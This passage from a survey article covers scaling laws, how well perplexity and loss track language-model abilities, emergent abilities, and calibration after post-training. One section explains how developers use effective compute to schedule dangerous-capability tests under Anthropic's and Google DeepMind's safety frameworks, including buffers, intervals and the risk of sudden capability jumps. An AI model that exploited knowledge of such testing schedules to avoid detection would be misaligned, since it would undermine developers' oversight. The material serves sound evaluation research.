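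The constants themselves needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. They fitted the same formula and obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the two sets of constants give:

| Term (nats per token) | Published constants | Revised constants |
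|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Limited training data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The original paper's confidence interval was also so narrow that it would have required around 600,000 training runs.

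The revision supports the paper's practical advice. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the paper's other two methods agreed with that choice. The revised constants also give about 20. This ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Including that would favour smaller models trained for longer.

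The two fits predict nearly the same loss, but their floors differ by 0.12 nats, which is most of the 0.16 nats of improvement still possible under the revised formula. The floor also changes with the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and its coefficients imply a floor of about 1.87 nats. E is therefore extrapolated from a particular set of runs, and developers cannot treat it as a measurement of the entropy of English.

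### How far the laws reach

Later research has tested the formula over wider gaps in scale and on other kinds of model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when all the runs are included in the fit. The paper then fitted it only to runs with little compute and tested it on larger runs, using up to 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were less accurate, and they got worse as the gap widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one range of scales to another.

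The general form is nevertheless common. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites work that found such laws across data mixtures, network designs and training algorithms. They also apply to diffusion language models, which do not have to write text from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the best model size and amount of data again grow at the same rate, but these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

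Researchers also have partial explanations for the exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, another to the network's width, and a third to its depth. If width and depth grow together, the number of parameters grows as the cube of either, so the loss from limited size should fall as N^(−1/3). The revised exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are both within two standard errors of one third, whereas the published 0.28 for data is further away. The evidence for width and depth is weaker than for training time, because the study's main set of models covers a limited range of sizes.

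*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) looks for the cause of scaling laws in the text. It measures how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer, which Shannon had estimated with human guessers, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. From these two measurements alone, it predicts how the loss should fall with more training data. The predictions closely matched experiments with two kinds of transformer, though only on two small datasets, one of them a collection of simple stories.

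### Predicting GPT-4 before it finished training

A developer can train a very large model only once or a few times, and has to choose its settings beforehand. Scaling laws allow the developer to test methods on small models and extrapolate the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the floor, to the losses of models trained by the same methods with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss, without using any results from that run. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

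The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI said it chose loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures. The GPT-4 prediction covered a much larger gap than the 2026 test of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales. The report omits GPT-4's size and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

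OpenAI also tried to predict coding ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the probability that a program it writes passes the tests. The report gives this approximate law, where the average is over a set of problems and α and k are positive constants:

−average(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The left-hand side has the same form as a loss, with the probability of success in place of the probability of a token. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before training ended, based on models trained with at least 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for most other groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

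The method cannot forecast performance on tasks that small models never complete. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts, OpenAI would need millions of samples to estimate its pass rate. The law therefore covers only problems that every model in the series solves at least once, given a large number of attempts. Loss on supplied text does not have this limit, because even a very poor model gives some probability to every token. The report also says that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task where larger models had been doing worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

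### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Developers then used the same curves to schedule tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests take time because experts have to elicit a model's best performance, whereas loss is available throughout training. Compute is also easy to track, but it understates progress when training methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by counting the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result.

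A scaling law converts a reduction in loss into an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose an older method follows Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, and a new method produces a model with a loss 8.6 percent lower than its predecessor's. The older method would have needed six times as much compute to reach that loss, because 6^(−0.050) = 0.914. Effective compute has therefore grown sixfold, even if the developer used no more compute than before.

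In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models periodically for warning signs of catastrophic risk. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, Anthropic said these tests took place "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also used effective compute to decide when to repeat its tests.

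This use of the loss is less demanding than a safety judgement, because effective compute determined only when to test a model, and the tests determined whether it was dangerous. Testing still had to be frequent enough to catch a capability before it became a serious risk, so Anthropic's policy included a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer". In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

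Effective compute could also miss improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic's 2023 policy assessed what a model could do with extra training, tools or better prompts costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A change that small barely increases effective compute, even if it adds a dangerous ability, so the policy also required evaluations at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

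The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and times its published risk analyses by the calendar and by Anthropic's own judgement of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a general Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public
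- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed

These rules govern when Anthropic publishes analyses, which include test results, but do not set a timetable for each test. Effective compute still appears in a footnote about the pace of AI progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and twice that rate of progress would make it 81-fold in a year.

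In April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it says provides for checks "throughout the model lifecycle" to detect when a model reaches a capability level that could bring severe risks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Developers also still cannot assume that progress will be smooth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

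### The case for loss as a general measure

Measuring loss requires only text and one run of the model over it, with no questions to write or answers to grade. Every token gets a score on a continuous scale, and test sets can be large (Kaplan and colleagues' had 660 million tokens), so the average is precise. By comparison, if a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which can hide a real difference between two models.

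Loss on new text is also hard to game. Making a model overconfident raises its loss on the tokens it gets wrong. Memorising old documents does not help with text written after training ended, except where the new text repeats them. A developer can still choose a favourable corpus or a long context window, so a fair comparison has to fix both in advance.

The theoretical argument is that good prediction requires knowledge. If a sentence begins "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of", the word "Mongolia" has a surprisal of 0.15 bits for a model that gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 10 bits for one that gives it 0.001. Predicting the last line of a calculation requires arithmetic, and predicting the next move in a chess game record requires some understanding of chess. Each regularity a model learns lowers its loss wherever that regularity appears.

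Some researchers express this as a claim about compression. A coding program can use a model's predictions to store each token in about −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens take little space. The recipient runs an identical model to recover the text, much as Shannon's imaginary twin did from the guess counts. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, a 1,000-token article would take about 350 bytes. Any pattern in the text allows a shorter code, so the best possible compressor would have to use grammar, facts and reasoning. On this view, compression is a form of intelligence that loss measures directly.

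The compressed size does not include the model, which the sender and receiver must both already have. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would take 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The compressed size therefore measures how well a trained model predicts, but not how much storage or training it required.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. It compared models' bits per character on several collections of text with their average scores on benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. Using bits per character made it possible to include models with different tokenizers. The relationship was nearly linear, both overall and within each area. On each of the three coding benchmarks, the correlation was between −1 and −0.9, meaning that models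 with lower bits per character tended to score higher.

The paper calls this relationship a universal principle, but a correlation between existing models cannot establish that. Larger models with more training tend to do better on both measures, so a strong correlation across a wide range of models would be likely even if compression were only one sign of general progress. The correlation also does not guarantee that compression will rank two similar models correctly, as Clarkson and Robinson's experiments with speech recognition showed.

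*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the linear relationship between compression and ability extends to programming in general. Earlier studies had treated code as a branch of natural language, but code has strict syntax and expresses abstractions through explicit structures such as functions and classes. The paper argues that the relationship needs separate study in code.

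## Whether lower loss means greater ability: the dispute since 2022

The near-linear relationship that Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 is between loss and average scores over several benchmarks. But on some single tasks, scores stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes while loss falls steadily, and then they rise sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could predict such an ability from smaller models' scores, because those scores show no trend to extrapolate.

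Some of their examples, with the scale at which scores rose above chance, were:

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

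GPT-3 failed on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, succeeded after training on about eight times as much compute. Failure at one scale was therefore weak evidence that models of this design could not do the task.

Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 benchmarks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one reason. They also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on Wikipedia text, but the plot looked like the one against compute because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in the models they had.

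They warned that risks might emerge in the same way. If a dangerous capability can appear without warning, tests on smaller models could be falsely reassuring.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues had noted that the scoring rule might contribute to the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell with model size, even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks.

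Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could produce the jumps by itself. Suppose a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is L. The probability of getting a token right is then p = exp(−L). If the answer has n tokens, and errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is:

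P(all correct) = pⁿ = exp(−nL)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Probability per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

When p rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the model makes two fewer errors per answer, but its score rises by only about one percentage point. When p rises from 0.90 to 0.98, it makes 1.6 fewer errors per answer, and its score rises by 55 points. A small test exaggerates the effect, because at p = 0.70 the model gets only about one answer in 1,250 right and will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions.

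Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole answer to be correct, performance on longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

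They also examined a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. Over 92 percent appeared under one of two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other, for multiple-choice questions, required the model to give the correct option the highest probability. When they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score for LaMDA, another Google model family, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, where the correct option counts as 1 and the others as 0. They also created jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

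Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not really independent, and they did not claim that emergent abilities are impossible. A smooth measure is not always more relevant. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a procedure may fail unless every critical step is right. In such cases a model's usefulness can rise sharply even though the underlying probabilities change gradually.

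Their result matters most for forecasting. A success rate of pⁿ has the logarithm n log p, which can follow a smooth trend while the success rate itself appears to jump. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability used average log pass rates, which change more smoothly for this reason. But the argument holds only if the loss on the answer itself falls smoothly, which a smooth fall in average loss on general text does not guarantee.

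### Thresholds in the loss

Loss offers another way to describe emergence, because models of different sizes can reach the same loss if they train on different amounts of text. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and basic design. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens of training.

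Models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, regardless of size. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. Twenty-eight smaller models, each trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens, followed the same curves of score against loss. Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models did too, except early in the training of the largest one.

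On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, a perplexity of about 9. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems). Du and colleagues suggested that these tasks were simply harder.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the threshold. The probability of the correct answer, like accuracy, began to rise only once loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but this did not show knowledge of the answers. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 ×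 0.25² = 0.75, so a model that starts out favouring certain options at random can approach 0.75 just by becoming evenly uncertain. No model scored below 0.75 until its loss fell below the threshold.

Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold, E is the floor under the loss, and the excess loss falls as (N₀/N)^α for a fixed amount of training text, then a model needs at least this many parameters to show the ability:

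N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

Training on more text can reduce the size a model needs to gain an ability. This helps explain why a smaller model trained for longer can have an ability that a larger one lacks. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model, for example, outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute.

The results support using loss to compare models, but not to forecast their abilities. Two models with a loss of 2.0 in this experiment would have had similar MMLU scores. But the scores of models with losses above 2.2 gave no evidence that improvement was close. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this tokenizer and mixture of text. Du and colleagues cautioned that larger models might not reveal further thresholds.

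### How wrong options affect multiple-choice scores

The Brier score and accuracy both depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer ignores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined this effect in five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each score through three steps:

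1. The model gives the correct answer a probability among all the texts it could write.
2. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of the listed options.
3. The evaluator marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the set of school science questions, the log-probability from the first step had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. After the second step, only 40 percent had a correlation that high. The third step weakened the relationship further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern, and using the Brier score did not restore predictability.

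Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.6. The surprisal of the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases, so the loss is the same whether the model is right or wrong. Clarkson and Robinson had already found the same problem in speech recognition.

Larger models usually gave more probability to both the correct and the wrong options. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) suggest forecasting the probability of each option of each question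 separately, but it is unclear whether these forecasts would be accurate enough.

### Predicting task scores from loss

Other researchers tried to skip these details and fit a curve directly from loss to task scores. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues used a formula of this form, where L is the loss on a validation text and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models:

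score = a × exp(c × L) + b

Since exp(L) is the perplexity, scores fall on a straight line when plotted against a power of the perplexity. To predict a larger model's score, a developer uses a scaling law to predict its loss, then uses the curve to convert that loss into a score. The trend was clearer for averages over dozens of benchmarks than for single tasks.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted the 46 tasks in that study by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. The tasks were established benchmarks, not unusual ones chosen to break the method.

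The difference between averages and single tasks largely reconciles the two papers. Irregularities on different tasks can offset each other in an average, and that average may be all a developer needs to compare two training methods. An evaluator who wants to know about one ability cannot rely on this offsetting and, on these figures, would more often than not be extrapolating a trend that did not exist.

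A trend found on a task in one experiment may also not appear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in the other project's. The two projects differed in the number of answer options, among other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left open the possibility that better measurement and fitting would make such predictions more reliable.

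The first half of the prediction, from compute to loss, can also be wrong if researchers don't tune the training settings, such as the learning rate, thoroughly enough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The outcome depended mostly on this tuning. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

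Small models were harder to tune. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million parameters. A developer who gives every model the same small amount of tuning will therefore overestimate the loss of the small models most, which distorts the curve. Any task scores predicted from that curve will include this error as well as the error in predicting scores from loss.

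### Low loss on an answer that is wrong

The disputes described above concern how scores change from model to model. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (early 2026), Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a single model can have very low loss on a text that it gets wrong. In their task, the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string exactly.

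The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model is a transformer that predicts tokens in order and represents their positions in a "compact" way, a condition that most common methods meet.
- At each step, the model outputs its most likely symbol.
- The software prevents any probability from reaching exactly zero, so no single token can have infinite surprisal.
- There is an infinite string α whose first N bits the model copies correctly for every N, and it gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

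Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is another string β of N bits that the model copies wrongly even though

loss on β < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

If the model copies α with complete certainty, γ is zero and the loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof relies on an earlier result about such transformers. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's output probabilities are almost the same for both. Flipping one bit in a prefix of α of length N gives a string β that differs from α in only 1/N of its positions. When N is large enough, the model reproduces α when it should reproduce β, and gets the flipped bit wrong. The surprisal of that bit may be high, but it has a fixed upper limit, and averaging divides it by N.

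For example, suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model flips one. It gives the correct value of that bit a probability of 0.001 and the correct value of every other bit 0.999. The loss is (999 × 0.0010 + 6.908) / 1,000 = 0.0079 nats and the perplexity is about 1.008, even though the copy is wrong.

This part of the argument depends on averaging and hardly at all on the logarithm, because the share of bits copied correctly would also look excellent, at 99.9 percent. Training on the wrongly copied string may not help much either. Veličković and colleagues show that the training signal from β vanishes as the loss on α approaches zero.

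The result is less clear-cut if the model samples its output instead of always choosing the most likely symbol. The probability of at least one error in copying α is then at most Nγ, which is 10 percent for γ = 0.001 and N = 100 bits. A model confident enough to copy long strings reliably will probably also answer β with α, while a less confident model will probably fail on both. The theorem does not cover strings too short for the output probabilities to become nearly identical.

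To test the prediction, the researchers used a string of zeros as α and changed its last bit to 1 to make β. They tested a small transformer trained only to copy and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google with 4 billion parameters. As the strings got longer, both models' output probabilities for α and β became more alike. The probability of continuing α stayed high for most lengths, while the probability of copying β correctly fell sharply, even though the losses on the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

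The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. It is most relevant to tasks where one wrong token among thousands makes the whole output useless.

### The trade-off between accuracy and confidence

Veličković and colleagues also found a problem that does not depend on long texts. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability c, which is its confidence. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is:

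L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Two models can then rank differently by accuracy and by loss:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 0.163 | 1.897 | 0.423 |

Model B has the lower loss even though Model A is right more often. When Model A is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 1 percent, so its few errors add a lot to its loss. At 99 percent confidence, Model A would need an accuracy of 91.0 percent to match Model B's loss.

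A curve of equal perplexity shows this required accuracy for every level of confidence. Models above the curve have lower perplexity than the starting model, and models below it have higher. If the starting model is right half the time, many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points to keep perplexity the same. As confidence approaches 100 percent, so does the required accuracy.

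The curve can also slope downwards. A model with 90 percent accuracy and 60 percent confidence has a loss of 0.551. A second model with 80 percent confidence has a lower loss if its accuracy is above 76.3 percent. Choosing by perplexity could therefore mean choosing a model that is more than 13 percentage points less accurate.

Whether this is a fault in the measure depends on what the evaluator needs. Model A's overconfidence is a defect if people will act on its probabilities, but not if only the chosen answer matters. Raising Model A's temperature to about 2.1 would reduce its confidence to 90 percent without changing any of its answers, and its loss would fall to 0.325, well below Model B's. Real models vary in confidence from one prediction to the next, so a single temperature adjustment will not always work this well.

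### Long documents and compressed models

Averaging causes the most trouble in practice on long documents. Fang and colleagues, in *What is wrong with perplexity for long-context language modeling?* (2025), observed that perplexity does not indicate how well models perform on benchmarks with long inputs. They attributed this to averaging over thousands of tokens, most of which a model can predict without using the distant parts of the document. Their alternative, LongPPL, calculates perplexity on far fewer tokens. Veličković and colleagues agreed that this would reduce the problem with averaging but not remove the effect of confidence.

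Related work suggests how a mismatch between loss and ability can arise. Some models keep a low perplexity even when the relevant information is too far back for them to use. Others do well on average but fail to retrieve facts from the middle of a long prompt. A model with a low loss on a long report may therefore still be unable to find a particular figure in it.

Perplexity can also miss damage to a model. Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, by quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, or by pruning, which sets some of them to zero. Perplexity is a common check on the result. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in six ways and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text and its scores on ten financial tasks. The original model had a perplexity of 7.22.

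| Compression method | Perplexity | Points lost, classification | Points lost, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

The first four methods are forms of quantization and the last two are forms of pruning. The classification average leaves out a share-price prediction task, on which every model scored close to chance.

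Ranking the six methods by perplexity put them in the right order for classification. For numerical questions, it put 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order but placed GPTQ above AWQ and RTN, although GPTQ lost more points than either. Perplexity thus revealed the severe damage from pruning but was unreliable among the milder methods. GPTQ raised the model's perplexity by only 3.7 percent, which would have seemed negligible by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, yet the model lost 5.5 points on numerical questions.

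The two groups of tasks were also scored differently. For classification, the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible labels. For numerical questions, the model had up to 2,048 tokens to write out its reasoning and reach a final answer. Small errors can accumulate more in a long answer, which may be one reason these scores fell further. The most heavily damaged model reached the token limit on about 45 percent of questions, usually because its output had become repetitive or strayed from the problem. Ye and colleagues did not establish why GPTQ in particular affected numerical questions so much.

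### When loss ranks models well

Loss is most informative when the models were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their training data is the same. This held across different model sizes, training settings, designs and tokenizers, so it is broader than Du and colleagues' result, which kept the tokenizer and design fixed. A developer can use the finding to compare training methods without predicting task scores. To learn what a model with a given loss can do, the developer still has to test a model with that loss.

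The correspondence between loss and ability concerns models that reached their loss through training. Compression changes a trained model's parameters directly, and Ye's results show that it can damage some abilities much more than others.

When models are trained on different data, their ranking can depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues' 2025 paper compares models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. With loss measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did. With loss measured on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so its models can have a low loss on code without being better at conversation.

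The validation text also has to resemble the inputs the model will be used on. Veličković and colleagues showed this with a transformer trained to decide whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps, up to 5,000. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy had one of the highest losses because it was very confident even when wrong.

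In both the compression study and Clarkson and Robinson's speech experiments, perplexity separated good models from bad ones more reliably than it separated similar ones. It also predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any single task, especially one on which all the models still score at chance.

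## What chat and reasoning training did to token probabilities, from 2022

Most research on scaling laws and loss thresholds used base models, but since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most people have used post-trained assistants. A base model's probability for a token estimates how often that token would come next in text like its training data. Post-training, especially reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good replies, whether or not its probabilities still match those frequencies. An assistant's probabilities still determine what it writes, but they are less reliable estimates of how often a statement is true or a phrase occurs.

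### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m:

calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

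Suppose 60 percent of a model's predictions have an average confidence of 95 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, and the other 40 percent have an average confidence of 55 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

Cross-entropy loss encourages calibration. If a model is 70 percent confident on a group of two-way questions but right on only 60 percent of them, its average loss is 0.696 nats. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce the loss to 0.673. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They argue that base models should be well calibrated wherever such adjustments are easy to learn, because training would already have made them.

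Reinforcement learning has no such effect if it rewards only correct answers. Suppose a model can tell that one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. If it chooses the first answer 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. If it always chooses the first, it is right 60 percent of the time. The reward therefore favours complete confidence. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

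The best-known comparison is in the 2023 GPT-4 report, where OpenAI plotted the model's confidence in each option against its accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions still did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the worse calibration did not come from a loss of knowledge.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU:

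| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, assistant (%) | Calibration error, base (points) | Calibration error, assistant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

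Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. On average, post-training added 13.1 points to the calibration error, and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's) added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the measure of confidence.

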